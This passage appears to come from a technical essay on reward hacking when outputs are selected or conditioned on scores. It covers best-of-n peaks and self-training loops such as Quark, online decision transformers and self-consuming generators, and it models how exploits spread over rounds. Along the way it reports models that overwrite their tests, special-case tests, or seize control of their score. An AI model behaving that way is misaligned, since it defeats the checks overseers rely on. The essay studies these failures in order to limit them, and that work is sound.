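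These curves don't show that strong selection usually fails. Taking the top eighth of answers did no harm in most of Gui and colleagues' tests, and Yu and colleagues chose their main reward model partly because it was a good setting for demonstrating reward hacking.

### Finding the peak

If true quality rises and then falls, the best target lies at the peak, and the label alone doesn't reveal where that is. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a way to calculate it from a sample of outputs whose true quality is known. Let u be an output's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let r(u) be the average true quality at that rank. The average quality of the best of n outputs is then

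∫ r(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du, taken from 0 to 1

The factor n · uⁿ⁻¹ moves weight towards the top ranks as n grows. Someone who has estimated r(u) can therefore work out the result for every n without running the selection again. The HedgeTune program finds the n at which the result stops rising.

By the same reasoning, raising a threshold improves average quality only if the items it removes at the cut-off are worse on average than the items above it. Average quality peaks where the two groups are equally good. In the example with a few exploits, this happens at a threshold of about 3.25, where both groups have an average quality of 1.62.

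Khalaf and colleagues also adjust how strongly selection favors high scores, using soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). A λ of 0 picks at random, and a very large λ always picks the highest score. They tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a score that was accurate except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. When the reversal affected only the top 5 percent, the best λ gave about 10 percent more true reward than always taking the highest score, once n reached around 50.

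A more realistic test used small reward models trained on preferences from a larger one, which stood for true quality. With some of the small models, the larger model's score rose and then fell as selection got stronger, and tuning λ or n kept it at the peak. Others disagreed with the larger model throughout, so the best choice was not to select at all.

Searching for a peak is easy if there is only one. Khalaf and colleagues state that for best-of-n and similar methods, the curve has at most one turning point, whatever the true reward. This is true of best-of-n if average quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, but not in general. Suppose that, ranked by score, the bottom 90 percent of outputs are bad, those between the top 10 percent and the top 0.1 percent are good, those between there and the top 0.001 percent are bad, and those above that are good. A single random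 output is good 10 percent of the time. The best of 50 is good 95 percent of the time, the best of 5,000 only 6 percent, and the best of a million almost always. Unless the condition on average quality holds, good results at every n tested so far don't show what will happen at the next one.

All of this requires someone to judge true quality for at least a sample. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a stronger reward model that is too expensive to use every time, but that model is another labeler with errors of its own. Where people can recognise an exploit on inspection, the 1/q bound shows how much checking they need to do:

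- **Checking ordinary outputs.** If 3,000 outputs from the base distribution contain no exploit, the rate is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. A request for the top tenth then returns at most 1 percent exploits.
- **Checking requested outputs.** If 300 outputs from the request itself contain no exploit, the rate there is below 1 percent with the same confidence.

The second check takes a tenth as much work because the request concentrates any exploits that earn the label. But it covers only the target tested, while the first covers every request that selects at least a tenth of the base distribution.

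Without any judgement of true quality, a user has only indirect signs. Yu and colleagues' penalty is one, but the user has to choose its weight, λ. On GSM8K with 512 answers, accuracy was 72.5 percent at a weight of 0.2 and 81.0 percent at 0.8. The researchers could see which weight was better because they had the correct answers. They also expect the best weight to be larger where the reward model is less reliable, but the user doesn't know how reliable it is. Gui and colleagues found that the shape of the score distribution is no substitute for judging true quality.

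Limiting the distance from the base distribution is safer but gives up some of the benefit. In 2025, Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed a version of best-of-n that limits this distance, measured as χ² divergence. According to Yu and colleagues, its results don't decline as the number of samples grows, but it rarely beats ordinary best-of-n when n is chosen well. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the decline.

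### Where a moderate target fails

The bound is weak when exploits are common. If 5 percent of a model's ordinary programs pass their tests by a trick, a model asked for the top tenth could return exploits half the time. In the invented game records described earlier, exploits made up 20 percent of the games with an ordinary return, so lowering the target would not have avoided them.

A moderate target also doesn't help when the labeler rates worse outputs higher throughout its range, as some reward models did on Gui and colleagues' Python problems. The best selection fraction is then 1, which means keeping every output regardless of its label.

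Some harms are too severe to accept even at a rate of δ/q. Suppose that one output in a million does damage equal to the value of 200,000 ordinary outputs. Without a request, the expected damage is 0.2 per output, so an output worth 1 is still worth producing. A request for the top tenth can raise the expected damage to 2, and the selected outputs would have to be worth more than twice as much as ordinary ones to make up for it. In a bandit like Russo's, a moderate threshold gives the best average reward, but every reward lies between 0 and 1, so no outcome can be this harmful.

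The bound also applies to whatever the label describes, which may be a whole attempt or a single step. If an exploit takes ten steps, and the base policy would take each one a tenth of the time, it happens once in 10 billion attempts. A model that picks from the top tenth of actions at every step could carry it out every time, if each step looked good on its own. Similarly, MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

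Labeling the whole attempt avoids this when actions have fixed results, as in writing text. In Russo's formula, each step multiplies an action's frequency by the probability of success after the action divided by the probability before it. The probability after one step is the probability before the next, so the factors cancel and leave 1/q for the complete text. When results are partly random, the factors may not cancel. Adding a model's selected outputs to its training data can also multiply the factors from one round to the next.

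Even when it works, a moderate target gives up part of the gain in quality. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the top thousandth of items by score has an average quality 2.38 standard deviations above the mean, and the top tenth has an average of 1.24. A user who asks for the top tenth instead of the top thousandth therefore loses almost half the improvement, whether or not the data contain any exploits.

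The loss is greatest for tasks where success is extremely rare in the base distribution. If one recorded attempt in a million succeeds, a request for success has a q of at least one in a million, and under the bound, an exploit just as rare could account for every output. A request for the top tenth would keep exploits rare, but almost all the outputs would be failures.

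## What happens when the model's own outputs are labelled and fed back

Many developers train in a loop. The model generates outputs, the labeler scores them, the developer retrains the model on the scored outputs, and someone asks for the top label again. Each round changes the base distribution for the next, so limits that hold for a single request can fail after several rounds.

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used such a loop to make the language model GPT-2 less toxic. They began with a pool of GPT-2's own continuations of 85,000 prompts, scored by Perspective API. They then repeated three steps:

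1. Sort the pool by score and divide it into five equal groups, each with its own label.
2. Train the model to predict each text given its label, with a penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2.
3. Ask the model for text with the top label, score the results and add them to the pool.

The researchers generated 25 continuations of each test prompt. At least one of the 25 was toxic for 52 percent of prompts with the original GPT-2, 4.4 percent with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and 3.5 percent with Quark. Perspective supplied both the training labels and these scores, but human raters also favored Quark over GPT-2, judging Quark's text less toxic in 21 percent of comparisons and GPT-2's in 7 percent. When they compared Quark with PPO on the same kind of prompt, they judged each less toxic in 12 percent of comparisons.

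*Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) applies the loop to agents. The method first trains a model on recorded attempts, then fills a buffer (the stored data for further training) with the highest-return attempts in that record. The model plays a full episode, the program labels it with the return it actually earned, and the new episode replaces the oldest one in the buffer. Choosing the highest-return attempts is already a round of selection, so any exploits in the original record are more common in the starting buffer than in the full record.

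Other developers fine-tune only on the best samples. Russo's examples include STaR, which trains a language model on its own reasoning when that reasoning led to a correct answer, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose developers combined this kind of training with reinforcement learning.

### How moderate requests add up

Suppose a model learns its data perfectly and each round's outputs replace the previous data. The top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth, so two rounds of asking for the top tenth have the same effect as one request for the top hundredth. In general, n rounds of asking for the top fraction q have the same effect as one request for the top fraction qⁿ. After six rounds of asking for the top tenth, an exploit that appeared in one in a million of the original examples can therefore make up all of the output.

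A fixed pass mark behaves differently, because selection stops once every output passes. After n rounds with a fixed label, the model's distribution is

pₙ(x) ∝ p₀(x) · p(label | x)ⁿ

This is the guidance formula with a weight of n, so in the earlier guidance example, exploits would make up 89 percent of the output after thirty rounds. But if a share c of the base distribution is certain to pass, no output can become more than 1/c times as common as it was at the start. A percentile target has no such limit, because some outputs always rank in the top tenth.

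The loop also weakens the claim that conditioning only reproduces behaviour already in the data. A model's mistakes produce some behaviour that no demonstrator showed, and the loop records that behaviour with a score. Zheng and colleagues encourage the policy to try new actions by requiring it to keep a minimum amount of randomness. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks accepts that an agent left in such a loop for long enough could come to treat reward hacking as normal.

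The outside score drives the change. One commenter on Marks's post pointed out that if a model generated whole episodes, including their rewards, and trained on them without filtering them, it would not change on average, because the updates would cancel out.

### The dispute over 499 of 500 episodes

Marks and another commenter disagreed about how quickly an exploit would spread. In Marks's example, one of 10,000 recorded episodes contains a new exploit, and the policy is asked for a result in the top 5 percent. A policy that switched entirely to the exploit would mispredict 499 of the top 500 episodes. Marks therefore expects the exploit to become slightly more likely at first and to spread only as more examples enter the record, which gives people time to intervene.

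A model's prediction loss on an episode is −log of the probability it gave to what happened. If the model uses the exploit once in 500 episodes, its average loss from predicting which strategy each episode used is 0.014. If it uses the exploit half the time, the loss is 0.69. Training therefore strongly discourages a sudden switch to the exploit, provided the request covers all 500 episodes. If someone instead requested the exploit's own reward, the model would have only the exploit to imitate.

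The commenter replied that an agent with a good model of its environment can change its plan after a single experience. For example, a mouse that finds the food in a different arm of a maze may go straight there next time. The commenter also argued that larger networks do more implicit planning, and that a model that understands language could learn about a loophole just by being told.

Marks answered that an online decision transformer learns to behave like past episodes that obtained the requested reward. Even if it plans internally, it should plan to behave as those episodes did. This accurately describes the training objective, but a network can generalise in ways its objective doesn't determine. GPT-4o-mini, for example, special-cased tests more often after training on answers that never did. So the commenter's sudden switch is possible, though neither side offered an experiment showing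 it in a return-conditioned model.

Whether one extreme reward would shift the target, as the commenter worried, depends on how the program calculates the target. Suppose the program has stored 10,000 rewards, one of which is a reward of 10,000 from an exploit, while the rest follow a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. If the program ranks the rewards, as Marks's design does, the cut-off for the top 5 percent is about 125, and the exploit moves it by roughly 0.01. If the program instead fits a bell curve to them, the exploit raises the estimated cut-off to 266, which no episode without the exploit is likely to reach.

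The commenter also objected that a target can itself favour seizing control of the score. Marks answered that the model should behave like past episodes with the requested reward. That answer works for a single round, but over many rounds selection can favour seizing control even if the model never plans to hit the target. Suppose each round trains only on episodes that land close enough to the target, and that 40 percent of honest episodes do so, compared with all episodes in which the agent controls its score. The odds of seizing control then rise by a factor of 2.5 per round. Starting from 1 episode in 10,000, the behaviour reaches 49 percent of episodes after ten rounds and 70 percent after eleven.

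### One exploit, round by round

Extending Marks's example shows how much time people would have to intervene. If exploits always rank at the top, the model learns its buffer perfectly, and every request is for the top 5 percent, then the share of exploits in the output is the share in the buffer divided by 0.05, up to a maximum of 100 percent. The table compares two cases. In the first, the model's new episodes completely replace the old ones in the buffer. In the second, half the episodes in the buffer always come from human play without exploits, as Marks suggests.

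| Request | Exploits in buffer, all replaced | Exploits in output, all replaced | Exploits in buffer, half human | Exploits in output, half human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 4% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 3 | 4% | 80% | 1% | 20% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

In both cases, the exploit grows over successive rounds and fills the output by the fourth request. Human data reduces its growth from a factor of 20 per round to a factor of 10.

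People may notice the exploits early if they inspect a random sample of the new episodes. If the model's episodes replace the whole buffer and someone inspects 100 of the 10,000 new ones, the chance of seeing at least one exploit is 18 percent in the first round. It rises to 98 percent in the second, when exploits are still only 4 percent of the output. Inspection helps only if the inspector can recognise an exploit.

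Real loops could be slower, because a network may learn little from one example in 10,000 and some exploits are unreliable. An exploit that worked in 8 of 30 attempts, like the Qbert bug, would need one more round to become dominant. If play without the exploit improved enough to outscore it, the exploit would drop out of the top 5 percent and stop spreading.

Other departures from these assumptions make exploits spread faster. The model might find the same exploit again by accident, which would add examples. Updating the model after every episode has a larger effect. If 10 of the 10,000 stored episodes are exploits, the next episode has a 10 in 500 chance of being another. The number of exploits then grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 500 episodes, and exploits fill the top 5 percent after roughly 3,000 new episodes, compared with more than 20,000 in the version with separate rounds. Reserving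 half the buffer for human data would not slow the faster version, because exploits fill the top 5 percent before the earliest ones leave the buffer.

Reinforcement-learning experiments differ widely in how quickly models learn to exploit a flawed reward. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* compared rewards from a program checker that had a loophole with rewards from a secure one. The gap between them grew about five times more slowly than the model's reward, and no run within the budget reached a high rate of exploits. Some of the gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the weaker checker missed. By contrast, the small coding model that could overwrite its tests went from almost never doing so to doing it regularly within about 100 steps.

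Marks's proposed Qbert experiment would test the speed directly. A commenter suggested adding artificial exploits to NetHack, a difficult dungeon game that people already play well. Neither experiment appears to have been published.

### When the loop becomes reinforcement learning

Russo proves that a loop of this kind can be exactly equivalent to a standard reinforcement-learning method. Let ρ be the policy's success rate. Let ℓ be the imitation loss, which is the average over successful attempts of −log of the probability that the policy gives to the actions taken. At the moment when the policy has just collected the attempts,

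−∇ℓ = ∇ρ / ρ

Here ∇ stands for the direction and rate of steepest increase as the policy's parameters change. The left side is the direction imitation training moves the policy, and the right side is the direction that raises its success rate fastest.

The reason is short. The gradient of the success rate is

∇ρ = E[R · ∇log π(attempt)]

where R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and log π(attempt) is the summed log-probability of the actions taken. Failures contribute nothing. Averaging over successes alone, as imitation does, gives the same total divided by the share of attempts that succeeded, which is ρ.

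REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, follows ∇ρ, the gradient of the success rate. A developer who repeatedly collects new attempts and takes one small training step towards the successful ones is therefore running REINFORCE with a different step size, which is 100 times as large when the success rate is 1 percent.

If the developer takes many steps on the same attempts, only the first follows the policy gradient. The later steps move the policy towards a fixed target, the recorded policy conditioned on success. Russo argues that the successful attempts don't become outdated as the policy changes, because they define that target.

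The safety argument relies on a contrast between conditioning and reinforcement learning, which depends largely on how often the data change. On fixed data, an exploit can become at most 1/q times as common. When the data are constantly refreshed, training moves the policy towards whatever the labeler counts as success, and an exploit that the labeler passes gets full credit. A loop with a few rounds falls somewhere between the two.

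The identity covers training on successes alone, with a label that is either success or failure. The online decision transformer instead trains on all its episodes and relabels each with the return it earned. This relabelling conflicts with common reinforcement-learning algorithms such as PPO and the related GRPO, which compare the probability the policy now gives an action with the probability it gave when it acted. If the policy acted on a request for 100 but earned 60, the current probability is calculated for a request for 60 and the earlier one for a request for 100. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) found that this mismatch makes training unstable, and its method drops the relabelling.

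Repeated rounds can also stop improving the policy. Under Russo's assumptions, an exact round never lowers the true success rate if the labels record success correctly. But once a policy has settled on one way of acting, there is no variation to select from. If it has settled on an exploit, it may no longer produce honest attempts for a corrected labeler to reward.

### Retraining on the outputs people choose

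A similar loop can arise without any developer planning it. The image generator Midjourney offers four images for each request, and users choose which to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, and later models may train on them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed the effects of this kind of loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

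In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the output's reward. The next model trains on the chosen outputs. When K is very large, a round multiplies each output's frequency by exp(r), apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. After t rounds, the distribution is

pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(t · r(x))

This is the exponential weighting that makes Marks nervous, and it grows stronger with every round. Reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty of weight 1/t produces the same weighting. Suppose one output in a million is an exploit whose reward is 1 point higher than that of all the others. The exploit is still negligible after one round, but it makes up 55 percent of the output after 14.

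When K is finite, a round can multiply an output's frequency by at most K. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the rewards have an upper limit, the loop still ends with the model producing only the highest-reward outputs.

One experiment tested this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, a model generated 50,000 images and the program kept 2,500, using scores from a fixed classifier. When the reward was the classifier's estimate that an image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, the class proportions became steadily more unequal. This second reward did not target any particular class, so the loop was amplifying a bias in the classifier.

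The labeler stays fixed in those experiments, but people's tastes may change as they see more of a model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models this by moving users' preferences a little towards the average output after each round. When users initially preferred aeroplanes, a model trained only on chosen images went from producing about 10 percent aeroplanes to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. Cats came to dominate instead when users initially preferred cats.

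The changing preferences probably contributed little to this result. They moved by 1 percent per round, so the original preference still had 82 percent of the weight after 20 rounds. Repeated selection for a nearly fixed preference would explain most of the collapse. These studies also measured the mix of image classes, not how many images fooled the labeler, so they support the arithmetic of repeated selection but don't show how exploits would spread in a language model.

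### Slowing or stopping the spread

**Updating the labeler.** Marks suggests training the reward model on new human feedback during the loop, so that people can mark down the first attempts at deception or reward hacking. The arithmetic of the example shows how good the new labeler must be. If it misses a random fraction m of exploits and the model's own episodes make up a fraction f of the buffer, exploits grow by a factor of

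m · f / q

per round until they fill the top 5 percent. With the whole buffer replaced and q at 0.05, a labeler that catches 90 percent of exploits reduces the growth from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. It has to catch more than 95 percent to make them decline. If the misses are not random and the labeler never recognises one kind of exploit, that kind keeps growing by a factor of 20.

The developer must also rescore the stored episodes, or old exploits will keep their high labels. The people giving feedback may have adapted to the model's output, as Wei and colleagues assume. No published test appears to measure how well an updated labeler stops exploits in a return-conditioned loop.

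**Keeping original data.** By the same formula, a labeler that misses every exploit still won't let them spread if f is less than q. For requests in the top 5 percent, at least 95 percent of the buffer would have to be original data, far more than the half that Marks offers as an example. Ferbach and colleagues prove a matching result for choices among K outputs. If less than 1/K of the training data is generated, no output ever becomes more than

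(1 − f) / (1 − fK)

times as common as in the original data. With four choices and 20 percent generated data, the limit is 4 times, however many rounds follow.

Less original data can be enough when the rewards differ only moderately. In the experiment that rewarded the classifier's confidence, Ferbach and colleagues kept the class proportions roughly equal with two thirds real images, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Wei and colleagues kept the proportions nearly equal with 90 percent real images. Their proof that the loop settles on one outcome doesn't explain why 90 percent was enough, because at the settings of their main experiment it holds only if no more than about 1 image in 10 billion is generated.

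The choice of original data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to stay above 8 percent of the output. When half the data was original and spread evenly over the ten classes, all four fell to between 5.9 and 7.7 percent. When only a third was original but it was weighted towards those four classes, all of them stayed above 8 percent. Weighting the data this way requires knowing in advance which classes might disappear. According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data also fails to protect the loop when someone deliberately corrupts the choices.

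Original data also holds back good discoveries. If f is below q, a new honest strategy that always ranks at the top will fade from the buffer just as an exploit would, even though the purpose of the loop was to improve beyond human play.

Quark is less restrictive because it adds new samples to the pool without deleting old ones. Suppose that each round adds as many samples as the pool began with, that 1 of the original 10,000 is an exploit, and that the top label covers the top fifth of the pool. Without the KL penalty, every output would be an exploit from the 20th request, or from the sixth if each round replaced the pool instead.

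**Limiting the number of rounds.** Stopping early limits the total selection, and a developer can decide when to stop by checking the outputs. If the earlier check of 3,000 ordinary outputs finds no exploit, the developer can be 95 percent confident that requests for the top tenth return at most 1 percent exploits in the first round and at most 10 percent in the second. The check sets no limit for the third round, so to continue safely, the developer has to check new outputs as the loop runs. If 300 outputs from the latest round contain no exploit, the developer can be equally confident that the rate is below 1 percent and that the next round will raise it to at most 10 percent. These limits assume that the model adds no new exploits through its own errors.
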